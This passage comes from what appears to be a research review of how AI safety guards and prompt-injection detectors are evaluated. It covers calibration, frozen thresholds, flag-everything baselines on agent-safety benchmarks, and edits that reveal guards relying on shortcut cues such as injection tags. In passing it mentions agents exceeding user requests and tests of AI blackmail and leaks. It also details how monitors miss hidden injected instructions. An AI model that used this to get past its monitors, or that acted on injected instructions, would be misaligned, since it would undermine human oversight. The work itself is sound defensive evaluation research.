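| Llama Guard 3 | 0.80–0.94 | above 0.999 | 0.671 | 0.619 |
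| HarmBench classifier | 0.65–0.86 | above 0.999 | 0.775 | 0.517 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.94–0.97 | 0.916 | 0.320 | 0.333 |
| WildGuard | 0.97–0.99 | 0.331 | 0.255 | 0.626 |
| Prompted judge | 0.79–0.86 | 0.129 | 0.397 | 0.489 |

Every detector scored between 0.42 and 0.53 on the seventh, which contains rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. This result is inconclusive because the texts exceeded the 512-token limit.

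Llama Guard 3 and the probe held up best, with an AUROC above 0.6 on all six benchmarks in the table. WildGuard was the best detector of harmful prompts but ranked harmful responses below harmless ones. Sadhu and colleagues attribute this to its template, which, like the judge's prompt, instructs it to assess the user's request and not whether the response fulfilled it. An AUROC below 0.5 can therefore result from the wrong question in the template rather than from what the detector learned. In that case, correcting the template might help where a new threshold could not.

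### Detectors that ignore the rule

A compliance detector's output should change when the rule changes. Sadhu and colleagues refitted their probe on OmniCompliance with the rule deleted from every case, and its mean AUROC went from 0.952 to 0.955. Replacing each rule with one from a different field of law also gave 0.955. The probe was detecting cases that sound like violations, regardless of the rule.

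They then built a benchmark on which this could not work. Each of its 200 groups pairs each of two rules with each of two scenarios. In one group, the first rule lets a bank apply simplified checks to dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. The second rule swaps the limits. A retail account holding $2,500 breaks the first rule and satisfies the second, while an institutional account with the same balance does the opposite. Every rule and every scenario therefore appears equally often with each label.

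The existing guards and the original probe had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.54. Guards such as Llama Guard 3 scored this low because their design has no input for a custom rule. Latent Policy Guard accepts custom rules but still scored 0.535. When the researchers replaced a violated rule with its permissive counterpart, the guard changed its verdict in only 7.1% of the cases it had flagged, even though it identified the right rule at least 91% of the time. Probes retrained on the new benchmark reached at most 0.670.

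The prompted judge scored 0.507 when it had to answer with a single token, and 0.849 when it could reason step by step first. The second score comes from only 40 of the 200 groups and a single prompt. It shows that the task can be solved, but not that solving it requires step-by-step reasoning. When the rule changes, the fast detectors' ranking fails, and recalibration cannot fix it.

### Missed attacks with scores near zero

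In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested whether detectors at least give uncertain scores on unfamiliar inputs, which would let a security team have a person check those cases. The tests covered three released prompt-injection detectors and, later, a prompted judge. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset of direct attacks, then kept it unchanged for other kinds of attack.

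To measure confidence, Biswas averaged 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the detector's estimated probability of an attack. For the three released detectors, this average was between 0.99 and 1.00 on every kind of attack with enough misses to measure, while the share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%.

Part of this result follows from the thresholds. A detector misses an attack only if p is below the threshold, and the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so the average of 1 − p for missed attacks could not have been lower than 0.972. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that missed attacks had a mean p of roughly 0.001 to 0.007, mostly well below the threshold. The practical warning still holds, because a rule that sends cases with a p near 0.5 to a person would have caught almost none of these attacks.

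Calibration error, the usual measure of how well scores match probabilities, can hide the problem. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 detector had an error of only 0.062 on a set of 838 documents, 60 of which contained injected scams or misinformation. On those 60 alone, the error was 0.907. The overall error was low because most of the documents were harmless.

Both kinds of failure occurred on the same set of 150 attacks. Each attack hid an instruction in a document, telling a model to change its output, for instance by answering in emoji or in code.

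| Detector | AUROC | Attacks missed, frozen threshold | Harmless documents flagged, frozen threshold | Attacks missed, threshold reset to 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.424 | 69.3% | 39.7% | 99.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.625 | 69.3% | 14.5% | 96.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.585 | 96.7% | 2.7% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a judge | 0.909 | 80.5% | 0.1% | – |

At the frozen thresholds, the judge missed more attacks than ProtectAI-v2 did, but ProtectAI-v2 also flagged two-fifths of the harmless documents. When Biswas reset ProtectAI-v2's threshold to prevent those false alarms, it missed nearly every attack. The judge ranked most attacks above most harmless documents, and its false-positive rate was well below the allowed limit. Biswas calls the judge's result a pure calibration failure. That is plausible, but Biswas does not report the judge's recall after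 a threshold reset, and an AUROC of 0.909 does not guarantee high recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The judge's ranking also suggests a better way to choose cases for review. A team could check the highest-scoring inputs below the threshold, however low their scores. This would not help with ProtectAI-v2, whose ranking of these attacks was slightly worse than random.

### What 150 traces from the target can answer

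*DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method for checking changes to an agent's memory or skills before the agent adopts them. A language model compares the agent's behaviour under the proposed change with its behaviour under an alternative. The paper also adapts the method to ATBench, where the model compares each trace with a safe trace from a similar task.

The evaluation used 250 of ATBench's 1,000 traces as safe references, 150 to set the threshold and 600 for the test. DoppelVet had an AUROC of 0.771 on the test traces. The same language model scored 0.646 without a reference and 0.717 with a randomly chosen safe reference. AgentDoG 1.5, a newer version of the guard model AgentDoG, scored 0.751. With 600 traces, each of these figures has a standard error of about 0.02, so DoppelVet's lead over AgentDoG 1.5 could easily be chance.

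Unlike a zero-retuning test, this experiment measures how well DoppelVet works for someone who already has 400 labelled traces from their own environment. Even the AUROC depends on target data, as it does with AgentAuditor's memory of worked examples, because the 250 reference traces are part of the method.

The 150 calibration traces cannot affect the AUROC. They would affect recall and the false-positive rate, but Duan and colleagues do not report either for ATBench. The published result therefore does not show how well a locally set threshold works, although the experiment could have measured this.

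Calibrating on ATBench might have given an even less precise estimate of the false-alarm rate than VISTA-Guard's calibration on 108 harmless rows. Of ATBench's 503 safe traces, 250 are in the reference set and 207 are in the test set, which leaves 46 for calibration. Two false alarms among 46 traces give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 15% for the false-alarm rate.

### When to freeze and when to recalibrate

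Keeping every setting fixed tests the product as shipped. A customer who installs Qwen3Guard to check regulatory compliance and keeps its original threshold gets the F1 of 0.158, despite the model's good ranking. Many customers will have no labelled violations for choosing a better threshold. Those who do may find that the new threshold stops working when their documents get longer or their agents get new tools. Keeping the settings fixed also prevents researchers from fitting the threshold to the target benchmark's labels.

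Local recalibration measures the performance a careful deployer would get, which for Qwen3Guard is an F1 of 0.766 after ten labelled pairs. A frozen test alone would lead that deployer to reject a useful detector, and could lead them to choose ProtectAI-v2 over the judge because ProtectAI-v2 misses fewer attacks. Resetting a threshold to a chosen false-positive rate requires only harmless examples. Most organisations have plenty of these, but someone must check that no attacks are hidden among them. Testing whether the detector still catches anything requires labelled attacks as well.

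Researchers can run both tests on the same target benchmark if they run the one with the frozen threshold first. They can then set a new threshold on one part of the benchmark and measure recall and false positives on the rest. They should also state how many cases they used to set the new threshold, since a threshold based on ten pairs made the judge in Sadhu and colleagues' audit perform worse.

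## Checking whether the external benchmark measures safety

A detector with a frozen threshold can do well on a second benchmark, and even reach a high AUROC, without recognising danger there. On several agent-safety benchmarks, a rule that flags every trace has a higher F1 than most published guard models. On a dataset derived from AgentDojo, a rule that matches one tag and a few verbs gets most of the labels right. Developers who report a successful transfer should therefore check what else could have produced the score.

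### The score of a rule that flags everything

The easiest check is to calculate the F1 of a rule that calls every trace unsafe. On R-Judge, this is 0.69. On any benchmark where a share p of the traces is unsafe, it is

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

The benchmark's label counts are enough to calculate the F1 of a rule that flags every trace as unsafe. In ATBench, 497 of the 1,000 traces are unsafe, so this rule has an F1 of 0.66. Ten of the 17 models and guards that Li and colleagues tested on ATBench scored lower. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, had an F1 of 0.62. It flagged 89.5% of the unsafe traces, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 98% of the safe ones, which is worse than random guessing. QwQ-32B had some ability to tell them apart, since it flagged 19% of the unsafe traces and 4% of the safe ones, but its F1 was only 0.31.

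*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers agent failures that occur without an attacker, such as booking a hotel when the user only wanted a comparison. Of its 596 traces, 430 are unsafe, so the rule of labeling every trace unsafe has an F1 of 0.84. The main results cover the 536 synthetic traces, of which 400 are unsafe, and the rule scores 0.855 on these. All six guard models and seven of the thirteen general-purpose models scored lower. The table compares the rule with two of them. The balanced F1 comes from random subsets with equal numbers of safe and unsafe traces.

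| System | Unsafe traces flagged | Safe traces flagged | F1 | Balanced F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.8% | 11.8% | 0.843 | 0.806 | 0.761 |
| AgentDoG (7B) | 95.8% | 92.6% | 0.843 | 0.667 | 0.483 |
| Flagging everything | 100% | 100% | 0.855 | 0.667 | 0.427 |

Opus is clearly the better detector, as both the balanced subsets and macro-F1 show. On F1 alone, however, it ties with AgentDoG, and the rule scores higher than both. Wang, Hou and colleagues report all of these figures and point out AgentDoG's bias towards "unsafe".

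*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on R-Judge, and five scored below the rule's F1 of 0.69. o3-mini wrongly flagged only 3% of the harmless records and had an F1 of 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 96% of them, yet its published error rates imply nearly the same F1, about 0.70.

Yuan and colleagues compared eleven models on R-Judge with random guessing, which has an F1 of 0.51, and four models beat it. If a share p of the records is unsafe, a detector that flags a random share q of all records has an F1 of 2pq / (p + q). This rises with q, so a detector with no ability can improve its F1 by flagging more records, and flagging everything is a harder baseline to beat than random guessing.

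Averaging over several benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues averaged the F1 of 20 systems over six benchmarks. The rule of flagging every trace would average 79.8 out of 100 and take fifth place, just ahead of AgentDoG-4B. It would get 100 on AgentHazard because, as they acknowledge, their version has no safe traces. On OpenAgentSafety it would get 79.1, while the best system, RePolicy, got 62.8. On their version of HINTBench, AgentDoG-4B and the rule both get exactly 90.25, so AgentDoG-4B probably flagged every trace too. The rule is useless in practice, so these comparisons show a weakness in F1 more than in the systems that score below the rule.

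Some guards pass this check easily. Feng and colleagues report a lowest F1 of 88.3 for HazardAuditor across its three benchmarks, while the rule would score about 70 on each. This is good evidence that HazardAuditor can tell the two classes apart, but it does not show how it does so.

A detector's score also depends on whether every step or every run counts equally. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger examined TS-Guard, a guard model that judges each step before the agent takes it. On steps from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, its F1 was 0.902, compared with 0.836 for flagging everything. Unsafe steps are very common there because harmful runs average 7.3 steps and harmless ones 1.7. When every run counts equally, F1 falls to 0.719 for TS-Guard and 0.535 for flagging everything, so TS-Guard's lead grows from 0.066 to 0.184.

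### Judging traces and behaving safely

The R-Judge comparison is part of a broader July 2026 audit in which Wang, Han and colleagues examined whether a developer choosing a model could use one agent-safety benchmark in place of another. They ran up to 22 models on four benchmarks. R-Judge tests a model as a detector, and the other three test it as an agent. InjecAgent and AgentDojo measure whether the model follows injected instructions, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task it completes at a user's request.

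Eighteen models had usable results on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and the three benchmarks ranked them differently. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 but raised the most false alarms on R-Judge. Its AgentHarm score may also overstate its safety, because the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent agent can score well.

The audit shows that small samples can mislead. After seven models had been tested, there seemed to be a trade-off, because models that raised fewer false alarms on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm (rank correlation −0.64). Across all 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of the random sets of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

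They also gave the models two tests of academic knowledge, MMLU and GPQA, to see how much of each safety score might be explained by general ability. F1 on R-Judge had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of harmless records a model labelled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16. A prompted monitor built on a more knowledgeable model will therefore tend to have a higher F1 on R-Judge, but it may raise just as many false alarms.

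After adjusting for knowledge, the researchers compared the safety scores with three outside measures: success on ordinary tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and refusal of harmful prompts under three known jailbreak templates. The largest association was between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, with a rank correlation of 0.72 across 19 models (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so one would expect them to agree. The correlation is also sensitive to missing data, because two models had no usable AgentHarm score. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the correlation would have been 0.46 and the interval would have included zero.

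The AgentHarm result is about how models behave as agents and provides no evidence about detectors. A model could refuse every harmful request and still fail to notice a hijack in another agent's trace. The correlation between correct labelling of harmless R-Judge records and jailbreak safety was −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero with 20 models. For someone choosing a detector, the useful findings are that R-Judge's F1 rewards constant alerts and tends to rise with general knowledge.

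The benchmarks compared by Wang, Han and colleagues measure different behaviours, so their rankings can differ even if each benchmark measures its own target well. The researchers therefore do not conclude from the conflicting rankings that any of the benchmarks is invalid. In their view, a score can be valid for one use and not for another, and these benchmarks are not valid as replacements for one another.

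### Three questions about a cue

Macro-F1 and balanced accuracy expose a rule that flags everything, but they do not expose a detector that relies on a cue such as a tag in the text. In October 2026, Demirkiran and Ernstberger proposed three questions for finding such cues:

1. Can a crude rule that uses only the cue predict the benchmark's labels?
2. Do the guard's decisions follow the cue?
3. Does the guard change its decision when someone edits only the cue?

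They applied all three to 1,220 steps from AgentDojo runs, 352 of them unsafe. AgentDojo's attack templates put the injected text between "INFORMATION" tags. Every unsafe step has these tags in its history, and so do 37% of the safe ones. For the first question, they flagged a step if its history had the tags and the agent called a tool whose name began with one of 11 verbs, such as "send" or "delete". This rule had an F1 of 0.802 and caught 97% of the unsafe steps.

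They also tried a lookup table that gave each tool name its most common label. Its F1 was 0.901 when the training data included other runs from the same domains, but 0.495 when they held out a whole domain, because only 17% of the steps then used a tool in the table. Holding out a domain would not reveal reliance on the tag in the same way, since the attacks in every domain use it.

Finding that a cue predicts a benchmark's labels does not show that a guard uses it. In LinuxArena, a collection of agent runs on live software systems, attacks tend to have shorter commands, and average command length alone separates them from honest runs with an AUROC of 0.910. Demirkiran and Ernstberger grouped the runs by command length to test whether a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 was only reacting to length. Within the groups, the monitor's AUROC was 0.896, compared with 0.607 for length, so the monitor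 must have used other information.

For the second question, they compared how often each guard blocked safe AgentDojo steps with and without the tag. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a prompted guard, blocked 74.5% of the tagged steps and 0.4% of the untagged ones. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5.6 Luna (11.2% and 0.7%) and TS-Guard (9.7% and 6.0%). Tagged steps come after an injection, so even Haiku's large gap may be a reaction to the attacker's instruction rather than to the tag around it.

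### Changing one detail in 64 steps

To answer the third question, Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose 64 tagged steps, with eight safe and eight unsafe ones from each of AgentDojo's four domains. They fixed the selection before running any guard on edited text. Each step had five versions:

- the original;
- one in which the tag read "UNTRUSTED EXTERNAL CONTENT" and the text inside it stayed the same;
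- one in which meaningless codes replaced the tool names, while the tools' descriptions and arguments stayed the same;
- one with both changes;
- a placebo, in which only the spacing of the data changed.

The placebo shows how much a guard's decisions change after an edit that should not matter. Repeated calls are also necessary because a language model can give different answers to identical input. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 6% to 7% of such comparisons. With a single call per version, those differences would have looked like effects of the edits. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore ran Haiku and Luna three times on every version, in a mixed order, making 960 calls per model.

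Haiku blocked all the unsafe steps in every version, so the edits affected only its false alarms:

| Version | Safe steps Haiku blocked | Change in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.1% | – |
| New tag | 36.5% | −16.7 (−30.0 to −5.9) |
| Coded tool names | 76.0% | +22.9 (+5.6 to +39.2) |
| Both changes | 47.9% | −5.2 (−17.2 to +5.2) |
| Placebo | 50.0% | −3.1 (−13.5 to +5.4) |

Across all 64 steps, the new tag lowered the share that Haiku blocked by 8.3 percentage points, and the coded names raised it by 11.5. Both effects remained after subtracting the placebo's effect. The same guard would have been 82% accurate on a benchmark with the new tag and 62% accurate on one with coded tool names, although the agents' actions were the same.

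The other guards' decisions changed little. Luna's blocking rate stayed the same with the new tag and rose by one point with the coded names. A compressed version of TS-Guard, which always gives the same answer to the same input, changed 3 of its 64 decisions when the tag changed. GPT-5.5 also changed 3, but the researchers ran it only once per version, so some of those changes may be noise. They chose Haiku for the repeated test because it had the largest gap on the second question, so its result shows that a guard can be this sensitive, but not how common such sensitivity is.

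A changed decision is evidence that Haiku relies on a shortcut only if the edit left everything relevant to safety unchanged. Demirkiran and Ernstberger intended their edits to do this, but they had no independent reviewers check them, and both edits may have changed relevant information. Unlike the old tag, the new one states directly that the text comes from an untrusted source, and a good guard might use that information to recognise that the agent had ignored the injection. The coded names remove information, since "send_email" is easier to assess than a random code, and extra caution about an unfamiliar name may be reasonable. Demirkiran and Ernstberger describe the result as sensitivity to these exact edits.

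An unchanged decision is not conclusive either. A guard might use several cues that usually occur together and reach the same verdict when one is removed. A guard that treats any tagged text as suspicious would also pass this test, because the edit reworded the tag without removing it.

### How a shared cue can produce a good transfer

Suppose that a team trains a guard on benchmark A, freezes it and tests it on benchmark B, where it catches 93% of the hijacked traces and flags 7% of the harmless ones. This looks like an excellent transfer. But the attacks in both benchmarks come from the same template, which puts a meaningless tag around injected text. Such overlap is plausible because benchmark developers often reuse one another's cases. Dividing B's traces by whether they have the tag might give these invented figures:

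| Traces in benchmark B | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked, with the tag | 950 | 931 |
| Hijacked, without the tag | 50 | 1 |
| Harmless, with the tag | 50 | 49 |
| Harmless, without the tag | 950 | 19 |

The guard flags 98% of the tagged traces and 2% of the others, whether or not the agent was hijacked. It has learned to detect only the tag. Most safeguards in a careful transfer study would not reveal this. The threshold was frozen, the target has harmless traces, and macro-F1 is high. A within-target control would not reveal it either, because a detector trained on B can also score well by learning the tag.

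Asking the first question would show the team that something may be wrong, because a simple search for the tag catches 95% of the hijacked traces in B and flags 5% of the harmless ones, which is slightly better than the guard. The team should choose this rule on A and apply it to B unchanged, as it did with the guard, because a cue can explain a detector's success on both benchmarks only if it predicts the label in the same way in both. For example, fixed attack phrases reveal the labels in AgentDojo, but they could not help detectors trained on AgentDrift, where different cues revealed the labels.

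On the second question, the table shows that the guard flags 49 of the 50 harmless traces with the tag and 19 of the 950 without it. It also misses 49 of the 50 hijacks without the tag. This is strong evidence that the guard's flags are associated with the tag, but the tag may not be the cause. The tagged harmless traces might be runs in which the agent nearly obeyed an injection, and the untagged hijacks might be unusually subtle.

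For the third question, the team would delete the tag from the hijacked traces, leaving the injected instruction and the agent's actions unchanged. It would also add the tag around ordinary tool outputs in the harmless traces, and make a placebo version in which only the spacing changes. If the guard relies on the tag, its recall will fall from 93% to about 2% and its false-positive rate will rise from 7% to about 98%, while the placebo edit will have little effect on either rate. A guard that recognises hijacks would still flag the edited attacks, because the agent still does what the attacker wanted. This result would be easier to interpret than Haiku's because the tag has no meaning that a good guard could use. Reviewers who do not know which version is the original should still confirm that the labels are correct for both.

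Matching each attack with a harmless trace helps only if the harmless trace also contains the cue. Li and colleagues built ATBench's safe and unsafe traces from the same scenario outlines, so a trace's topic is little help in predicting its label. In some of the safe versions, however, they removed the danger instead of having the agent resist it. The presence of an injection may therefore help to predict the label, and a team could test this by running a detector of injected text on the benchmark.

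If removing the tag did not substantially lower the guard's recall, the team could rule out the tag as the main explanation. Cues the team had not thought to edit, such as the wording that made Fomin's datasets easy to tell apart, could still explain the recall.
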